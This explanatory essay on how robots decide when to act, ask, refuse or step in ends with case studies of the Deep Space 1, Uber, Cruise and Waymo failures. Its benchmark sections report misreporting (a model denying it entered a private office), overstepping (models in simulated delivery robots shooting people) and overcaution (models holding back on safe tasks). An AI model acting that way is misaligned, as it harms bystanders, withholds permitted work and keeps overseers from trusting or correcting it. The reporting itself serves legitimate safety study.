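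Suppose a designer gives a home robot a cost for each metre it travels: 1 on tile, 2 on carpet and, by default, 1 on anything else. The designer tests it only in homes with tile and carpet. If c̃ stands for these stated costs and c for the true ones, the robot's belief about the true costs is

P(c | c̃) ∝ P(c) × P(c̃ | c).

The last factor is the probability that a designer whose true costs were c would have written the stated costs c̃. It is high if c̃ leads to behaviour in the test homes that is good as measured by c.

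In one test home, the robot takes a shortcut across 3 metres of carpet instead of going 8 metres round on tile. If the true penalty for carpet were 20 a metre, perhaps because the wheels ruined it, the shortcut would have a penalty of 60, compared with 8 for the tile route. A designer who saw that would almost certainly have raised the stated penalty of 2 a metre, so the robot can be fairly confident that the true penalty is not that high.

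Now the robot meets a strip of wet varnish in a new house. The test homes had no varnish, so the designer would have seen the same behaviour whatever the true cost of crossing it. The stated cost of 1 therefore gives no information about varnish, and the robot has to rely on its prior beliefs about unknown surfaces. Suppose it assigns a 10% chance that varnish costs 50 a metre and a 90% chance that it costs 1. The direct route crosses 4 metres of varnish, and the detour is 10 metres of tile.

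| How the robot decides | Cost of crossing | Cost of detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the stated costs literally | 4 | 10 | Cross |
| Averages over its beliefs | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 200 = 23.6 | 10 | Detour |
| Assumes the worst case | 200 | 10 | Detour |

If the chance of damage were only 1%, the average cost of crossing would fall to about 6 and the second robot would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues programmed their robot to plan for bad cases instead of averages. In small simulated worlds, it avoided lava that the designer had not considered.

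A robot that always assumes the worst also avoids harmless new things, such as a new doormat. The method also works only if the robot recognizes that a surface is new. If it mistakes wet varnish for shiny tile, it has no reason for doubt. If the varnish covers the whole width of the hall, the robot can't go around it and has to do nothing or ask.

### KnowNo and the decision to ask

The best-known method for deciding when to ask is KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues described in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). In their opening example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two on the counter, one metal and one plastic. A language model proposes several actions and assigns each a probability. These probabilities are often unreliable, so KnowNo corrects for this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method.

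The developers first collect N example situations with known right answers. For each one they record a score, s = 1 − (the probability the model gave to the right answer), so a high score means the model did badly. They choose an error rate ε, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the score at position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

as the threshold q, where the brackets mean rounding up. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q. If exactly one option remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks.

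With 400 examples and ε at 0.15, for instance, q is the 341st score. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps any option with a probability of at least 0.2. Suppose somebody asks it to put the tea on the table, and the model assigns 0.55 to the desk, 0.35 to the side table and 0.10 to everything else. Two options remain, so the robot asks which table the person means. If the desk had received 0.9, the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

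KnowNo guarantees that the options the robot keeps include the right one at least 1 − ε of the time, here 85%. If people always answer its questions correctly, the robot also chooses the right action at least that often. This holds no matter how badly the model estimates its own probabilities, although a robot with a poor model has to ask for help more often. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

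The proof assumes that new situations come from the same source as the examples. This assumption fits a home robot poorly, because the robot will encounter situations unlike any its developers collected. The guarantee is also an average over all requests. If 5% of requests concern medicine, the robot could get every one of them wrong without asking and still meet its 85% target.

Later work has tried to target the questions better. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fisac reduced unnecessary questions by having the model use stored examples to reason about a task's ambiguity before it scored the options. More recent methods also consider consequences. *CASEL* (2026), which is for software agents, routes each proposed action according to its risk weighted by consequences, and *CATWAY* (2026) applies costs and calibrated confidence to robots' three-way decisions.

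A simple rule shows why consequences matter. If the robot is right with probability p, a wrong action does harm L and a question costs c, it should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c.

Suppose a robot is 95% sure it has understood a request, and asking a question does 0.5 units of harm. Putting tea on the wrong table does 2 units of harm, so the expected harm of acting is 0.1 and the robot should act. Handing over the wrong pills does 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 5 and the robot should ask. A single confidence threshold would treat the two requests alike because the robot is equally sure of both.

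The cost c is easy to underestimate. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends judging a request for help by the person's response time and burden as well as by what the robot learns. It adds that looking for a better view or carefully probing an object can itself be hazardous. For example, a robot that leans over a sleeping resident to read a label creates a new risk while trying to resolve another.

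### Tests of asking and handing over

In July 2026, Parada announced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for such decisions, along with the Gemini Robotics 2 models. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether an AI agent in charge of a robot refuses tasks that break operating limits and triggers a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close. It also tests whether the agent avoids giving the action model tasks it probably can't do, and asks for human help when an instruction or scene is unclear. The announcement gives no scores for the benchmark.

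*ARC* (2026) argues that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but insufficient, because a model can pass it even if nobody has decided what a particular robot may do at a particular site. For example, a care home might allow robots to run baths but not to lift residents, and a robot couldn't infer that rule from general good judgement alone.

In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed models 540 short image sequences from robot tasks and asked for the next step, which had to be one of six kinds of response. The table shows how often each of three models chose the right kind, with examples adapted to the tea errand.

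| Right response | Example | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The desk is clear | 57.9% | 73.7% | 77.2% |
| Proceed with precautions | A laptop is on the desk, with room beside it | 69.1% | 70.4% | 63.6% |
| Ask | There are two cups of tea | 88.9% | 92.2% | 12.2% |
| Refuse | The person wants tea poured over a rival's laptop | 79.7% | 68.4% | 65.8% |
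| Recover alone | The gripper missed the cup | 55.6% | 51.5% | 80.8% |
| Hand over to a person | Tea is running into a power strip | 90.6% | 90.6% | 9.4% |

Claude and Astra asked or handed over to a person in about nine in ten of the cases where they should have. They more often erred by asking, handing over or adding restrictions when they didn't need to. Claude held back on 24 of the 57 tasks that were safe to continue, and passed 22 of 99 recoverable failures to a person. Qwen, an open model, made the opposite mistake and tried to recover alone in 45 of the 53 cases that needed a person.

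To get full marks, a model had to choose the right response, identify the danger and propose a workable next action. On that measure, Claude scored 61.5%, Astra 57.2% and Qwen 26.9%. In the cases that called for precautions, Astra's proposed handling was inadequate 27.1% of the time even after it had chosen the right response and identified the danger.

Training can easily turn a model that isn't cautious enough into one that is too cautious. Cui and colleagues trained a small version of Qwen on 40,000 safety examples, and its full-marks score rose from 13.1% to 27.4%. But it then handed 55.6% of recoverable failures to a person too early, up from 7.1%, and held back on 71.9% of the safe tasks.

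These tests used frames from AI-generated video, and no robot moved. The right answer was also sometimes debatable. When three other experts labelled a sample of the cases without seeing the reference answers, their majority vote matched the reference in 91.7% of the sequences. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that no benchmark yet measures whether real robots do what real users want over repeated sessions. This gap is serious because a robot could ask far fewer questions if it remembered, for example, that a resident likes her bath at 39°C.

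### Conditions for rejecting a command

In *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"* (2015), Briggs and Scheutz worked out when a robot should refuse an order. Their robot accepts a command only if it knows how to carry it out, is physically able to, can do so now given its other goals, is obliged to obey because of the person's role, and would be doing something permissible. If one condition fails, the robot can give that as its reason for refusing, and the person can then correct any misunderstanding.

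In one demonstration, a person told a small humanoid on a table to walk forward. It declined at the edge because there was no support ahead, but walked on after the person promised to catch it. In another, the robot declined to switch off its obstacle detection because the speaker lacked the authority to order it.

The demonstrations illustrate the logic well but include no measurements. They also reveal a weakness, because the robot accepted the promise without checking it and would presumably have walked off the table even if the person had been lying. The last condition, permissibility, is the hardest to check in a house. A robot can look up whether it knows how to hand something over, but whether doing so is permissible depends on the object and the person receiving it.

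Current models often fail here. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first with written questions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always gave safe answers to the written questions. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood its surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't measure how often the models would fail in everyday use.

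Refusals can be even rarer when orders are openly dangerous. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the RoboHarm benchmark recorded 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials on real robot arms, 20 of them from one model on one task. Astra did much better on the tasks that called for refusal in RoboRisk, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues.

### A robot that steps in

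Refusing an order prevents harm that the robot would cause. Alan Winfield and his colleagues wanted a robot that also prevents harm from other causes. In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), they gave a small wheeled robot an internal simulator of itself and its surroundings. Roughly twice a second, the robot simulated about thirty possible movements and predicted how each would affect itself and anyone nearby. If every movement left the person equally safe, the robot protected itself and continued its task. Otherwise it chose the movement that was safest for the person.

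Other small robots stood in for people, and a marked area of the floor represented a hole. When one "person" headed for the hole, the robot reliably left its route and moved into that person's path. When two did, it had to choose between them, and in 14 of 33 runs it saved neither, because it would start towards one, change course for the other, and arrive too late.

The robot dithered because it made a fresh decision at every cycle. When two people are in almost equal danger, a slight change in position or a little sensor noise can reverse their ranking. The belief-desire-intention agents described earlier avoid this by committing to a course of action. The robot could, for example, switch only if the other rescue looked better by a clear margin. But if the margin is large, the robot might keep heading towards somebody who has already stopped.

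Winfield's robot followed a fixed rule in a very simple world, but it shows that a robot protecting people without instructions needs a forecast of what will happen if it does nothing and a ranking of the outcomes. The forecast, the ranking and the robot's choice of how to protect people can all be wrong.

### How much discretion to allow

One argument for giving robots discretion is that people make mistakes. A robot that cannot question its orders will hand bleach to anyone who asks for it. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017) that if people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, a robot that infers those preferences can do better than one that obeys literally.

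Uncertainty about the goal can also make a robot easier to correct. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a robot that acts on its own judgement with one that lets a person veto the action first. If U is the action's value to the person, and the person vetoes it exactly when U is negative, then

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the expected value of deferring to the person, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. Suppose a robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers, and it thinks there is a 90% chance that throwing them out is worth 5 and a 10% chance that it is worth −20. Acting alone has an expected value of 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, and deferring has 4.5, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the value by less than 2. A robot that is certain of the goal expects to gain nothing by deferring, even if it is wrong about the goal.

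The case against discretion is that a robot's idea of what people want may be a worse guide than their instructions. Milli and colleagues found that a robot that infers what a person wants does badly when its model leaves out something the person cares about, and they recommend erring on the side of obedience. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Vanderelst and Winfield showed that small changes to a robot built to help people made it compete with them or act aggressively, since a robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will hurt them.

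Recent models give sceptics a more alarming example. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) put models in charge of a simulated delivery robot that had a gun among its tools. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance, then continued the delivery. In another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker in 20 of 30 runs. Gemini was at least protecting someone, but its instructions covered only a package. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone, so a capable model need not behave this way, but an owner would still want to know beforehand which kind of model is in the robot.

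Correcting a robot also depends on accurate reports of what it did. In experiments by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, despite knowing or suspecting that it had. If a robot changes its goals and then misreports its actions, its owner may never learn that it needs correcting.

The two sides accept different limits. Those who favour discretion want the robot to remain uncertain about its goal, accept a veto and follow principles that people can read. Sermanet and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, used data to generate written constitutions for robots and argued that people can inspect and change them. With the best one, a model's judgements matched people's 84.3% of the time, better than with constitutions written by humans.

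Those who favour obedience want limits that hold even if the robot misjudges the situation. *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy* (Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner, 2022) proposes building robots that reason about their own goals from formal models, so that engineers can certify the robots. *ARC* proposes that someone authorise each robot's actions at each site, and *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* proposes an emergency stop that is independent of the robot's reasoning. In the toasty bath example, a thermostatic valve would cap the water at 44°C, the limit in British safety guidance for care homes, however the robot interpreted the request.

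The two sets of limits are compatible, and an asymmetric rule would combine much of what is good in them. A robot that doubted its instructions could stop, ask or refuse, but could not adopt a new goal of its own. This would rule out the shootings and still keep the phone out of the sink. But it would also rule out Winfield's rescues, and if a resident slipped under the water while the robot was waiting for an answer, the robot would not intervene. People would therefore have to authorise some protective actions in advance, such as pulling the plug, supporting the resident's head and calling a carer, much as robotaxi companies already arrange for their cars to call remote staff. Each added action would make the robot more useful in an emergency but could also be triggered at the wrong moment, so engineers would need to test every action for false alarms as well as for rescues.

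## What missions and accidents show

Robotaxis on public streets take some protective actions without waiting for a human, such as pulling over after a collision, and call remote staff when they are unsure. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian along the road while pulling over after a collision. In 2025, robotaxis in the same city sent requests for help faster than staff could answer them.

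In most of the tests described so far, researchers chose the surprises. Deployed machines also meet unplanned ones, and their failures indicate which parts of deliberation need the most work. If planning is usually what fails, robots need better planners or stronger reasoning. But a robot that observes its surroundings incorrectly can still hurt someone even when its reasoning is correct.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

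In May 1999, NASA put a program called Remote Agent in control of Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. Its builders, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that operators normally send a spacecraft a timed list of commands. Remote Agent received goals instead, and its planner worked out a schedule on board, using a 20 MHz processor and 32 megabytes of memory. A second component, the executive, carried out the schedule. A third, Livingstone, compared the spacecraft's behaviour with a model of its parts to work out what had broken.

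The team simulated several faults. In one, the camera's power switch seemed to be stuck on. The executive could not turn the camera off as planned, so it dropped the plan, and the planner produced a new one that left the camera on. SpaceDaily reported that when a thruster seemed to be stuck off, Remote Agent switched to a different set of thrusters.

The planner also passed an unplanned test. The spacecraft's file of asteroids to photograph differed from the one on the ground, so the planner had to solve a problem that had not come up in rehearsal. But the team had designed the two-day scenario to avoid problems on which the planner was known to search for too long. Even then, their analysis showed that it would find no plan at about 0.5% of possible starting times.

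On the second morning, Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine on time. The planner and the spacecraft were healthy, but the executive had stopped. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain the fault, which lay in a loop with three steps:

1. A task checks a counter to see whether a new event has arrived.
2. If there is no new event, the task sleeps until the next one.
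3. When it wakes, it sends a signal to a second task.

If an event arrives between the check and the sleep, the first task misses it. That task then sleeps until the second sends another event, while the second waits for the signal in step 3. Neither can continue, which programmers call a deadlock. The fix is to make the check and the sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt.

More than 300 hours of system tests had never triggered this fault, because it depended on precise timing. Two years earlier, Havelund and colleagues had run a model checker on another part of the executive and found five errors, one of which had the same pattern. They did not check the rest, partly because they were only trying out the method and partly because the programmers had not yet written the faulty code. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about one week. After the flight,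 members of the group found the fault over a weekend without knowing beforehand where it was.

The failure was therefore one of acting. Remote Agent had met about 70% of its objectives when the team stopped it, and it met the rest in a six-hour run three days later. The mission's managers chose to fly that run without the patch, which had barely been tested, because they thought it was riskier than a repeat of a very rare fault.

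### On-board planning on satellites and Mars rovers

Later missions made on-board planning routine. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien et al., 2005) describes a satellite that searched its own images for events such as volcanic eruptions and floods. When it found one, its planner could change the schedule to take more images of it. The software ran until NASA retired the satellite in 2017.

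The Perseverance rover's navigation software, AutoNav, finds routes around obstacles on Mars by itself. Verma and colleagues reported in 2023 that AutoNav had evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres the rover drove in its first Martian year, or about 15.6 kilometres. The previous record was 2.4 kilometres, set by the Opportunity rover over 14 years.

These are good results for explicit models, in settings that suit them. On Mars, no one else changes the rover's surroundings, and the rover can usually stop and wait for instructions. Observing can still fail there, as in 2009, when the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap and never got out.

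In December 2025, Anthropic's language model Claude planned two drives for the Perseverance rover. People normally choose a rover's waypoints, the points along a route where it starts following new instructions. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude chose them using orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

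Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that Claude joined ten-metre segments into a route, then criticised and revised its own work. Engineers at JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the rover, reviewed the result and made small changes. In one narrow corridor, for instance, ground images showed sand ripples more clearly than the orbital images Claude had used, so the drivers refined the route there. Before sending the commands, the engineers also ran them through a simulation of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. On Mars, AutoNav still handled obstacles between the waypoints.

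ScienceAlert's *NASA Rover Drove Across Mars Without Human Control For Two Days* could mislead readers with its title, since people had reviewed and altered the route. In these drives, a foundation model successfully proposed a plan for others to check, much as Kambhampati recommended. The engineers expect this approach to halve their route-planning time. Two drives provide little evidence about reliability, though, and the one published correction concerned something the model had not been able to see clearly.

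### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a timeline of how the car's software had classified her. The last column below is a rough estimate, based on the speeds in that timeline, of the steady braking that would have stopped the car just short of her, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up.

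| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane | 2.8 to 3.9 m/s² |
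| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | 4.0 m/s² |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 4.2 m/s² |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | 8.4 m/s² |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, but the software predicted her movement poorly. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time it changed the object's class, it discarded the earlier positions. It therefore kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object, and often as one standing still. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

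At 1.2 seconds, the software finally predicted a collision, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the person in the driver's seat time to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began.

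After the delay, a collision was unavoidable, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber later allowed braking force to build up faster. If the car had braked that way starting 1.2 seconds before impact, with the same maximum deceleration of 7 m/s², it would have hit her at roughly 23 mph.

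The first failure was in observing, and the suppressed braking, a failure in acting, made it worse. Monitoring could also have helped. The software reclassified the object repeatedly within about four seconds, which was good evidence that it had not reliably identified what was ahead. A careful driver who couldn't make out a shape in the road would slow down, but the Uber car slowed only slightly, for a turn it had already planned.

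The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through newer software that kept an object's history when its class changed. The company reported that this version recognised the pedestrian and would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The simulation was Uber's own, and the software included other changes, but the result supports the view that keeping the object's history would have helped more than better reasoning.

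### The Cruise car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) pieced together a timeline from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent.

At 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could intersect, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. The Nissan hit her 1.9 seconds later. After that, the Cruise car tracked her only for brief intervals. When she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, immediate braking would have avoided hitting her. The car sent its braking command half a second later and struck her at 18.6 mph.

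The Cruise robotaxi stopped with the pedestrian underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. The software had classified the collision as a side impact, to which it was programmed to respond by pulling over out of traffic. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car also failed to register that it was already in the lane beside the kerb.

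A failure of monitoring led to a failure of goal reasoning here. In the terms of goal-driven autonomy, the car detected a discrepancy, explained it wrongly and adopted a goal that fitted the wrong explanation. It pulled over, which would have been sensible after a scraped door. In its recall notice, published by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Cruise conceded that the software could order a pull-over when the car should have stayed where it was, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground.

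When the woman's body resisted the car's movement and a front wheel spun, the monitoring software did detect that the car was not moving normally and stopped it. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. But the software never identified why the wheel was spinning, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff before it moved. They were connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Waiting a few more seconds would have been a minor drawback compared with the risk of moving a car with somebody beneath it. He suspects that Cruise had designed the car to move off quickly because its taxis had been criticised for blocking traffic.

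### Waymo cars in a power cut

Two years later, Waymo's taxis had the opposite problem when a power cut on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended the service until the next evening.

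The designers had foreseen dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat them as four-way stops, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog of requests formed. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

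A small excess of requests is enough to produce long waits. Suppose staff can answer 80 requests a minute and 100 arrive. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and the next car has to wait seven and a half minutes for an answer. At 70 requests a minute, there would be hardly any queue. (These numbers are invented, as Waymo has not published its own.)

The delay caused by asking a question can therefore depend on what other robots are doing. A confirmation that takes a few seconds on an ordinary day can leave a car blocking a junction for minutes when the whole fleet is requesting confirmation. If the car received the length of the queue, it could treat the junction as a four-way stop or pull over before reaching it.

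Each car had detected that its traffic light was dark, so observing seems to have worked. The weak point was diagnosis, which is part of monitoring. The cars apparently treated each junction as a separate problem, like the simulated builder that kept putting out fires without inferring that there was an arsonist. In response, Waymo is giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, which fits this reading.

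Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the scale of the disruption was concerning. The same fleet could face other city-wide surprises, such as an earthquake or a mobile network failure that would leave the cars unable to call for help.

### Where the failures began

The assignments below involve some judgement, because the functions overlap and one error often leads to another.

| Case | What failed first | What could have limited the damage |
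|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent | Acting | A timer that restarts the executive when it makes no progress |
| Uber | Observing | Slowing down for an object the software could not identify |
| Cruise | Observing, then monitoring | Staying still until a person had looked |
| Waymo | Monitoring | A fallback for when nobody answers |

None of these failures began in the search for a plan. Most of the software's choices were reasonable given its assessment of the situation, such as steering around an object it had classified as stationary or pulling over after what it had classified as a minor bump. This supports Ghallab and colleagues' view that search is no longer the main difficulty, but only to a limited extent, because three of the four cases concern driving, which needs less planning ahead than most housework.

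Better reasoning would have helped more in the Cruise and Waymo cases than in Tempe. The Cruise car had tracked a pedestrian, recorded her being hit, lost sight of her and then struck something. A model with general knowledge could probably have inferred where she was, and it had time to do so because the car had stopped. The Waymo cars had minutes to work out that the whole district had lost power. In Tempe, the entire episode lasted 5.6 seconds, far less than Astra typically needs for one decision, so only a fast component could have saved the woman.

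### The limits of case reports

A single accident can prove that a kind of failure is possible and show how it happens. The deadlock on Deep Space 1 did both, although it had never appeared in hundreds of hours of tests. Accidents are much less useful for estimating how often something fails. The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, calls the October crash the company's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. With only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one injury per 900,000 miles or so to one per nearly 200 million.

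These cases also lack a comparison group. Nobody can rerun the power cut with human drivers in the same cars, or with robotaxis that never ask for help. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes a design choice look worse than it may have been. Uber's delay before braking was disastrous in Tempe, but its fear of needless hard braking was reasonable. Another vehicle had rear-ended the test car in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, and braking hard for false alarms could have caused more such collisions. After removing the delay, Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

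The companies involved also control much of the evidence. The NTSB is independent, but it relied on data from Uber. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and Smith (2024) points out that the firm's report leaves out General Motors' internal discussions. Exponent's report is heavily redacted. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the car had accurately detected and tracked the pedestrian. Koopman, using the same report, emphasises that the car lost track of her two seconds before the impact. Both descriptions can be true of different moments, but they give different impressions of the car.

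Early accounts are even less dependable. On the night of the crash, Cruise's communications staff did not yet know about the dragging, so they drafted a statement for reporters saying the car had stopped immediately after the impact. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but the company did not point it out when it briefed state and federal regulators that day.

Successes leave fewer records than failures. The investigators of the Uber accident did not count how often the car had coped with people crossing outside a crosswalk. Waymo reported the junctions its cars crossed, but not how many cars got stuck or for how long. In an online comment on the stoppage, Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, asked Waymo to disclose much more. With the number of requests, the waiting times and the number of blocked junctions, outsiders could work out how often the cautious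 rule helped and how often it hindered.
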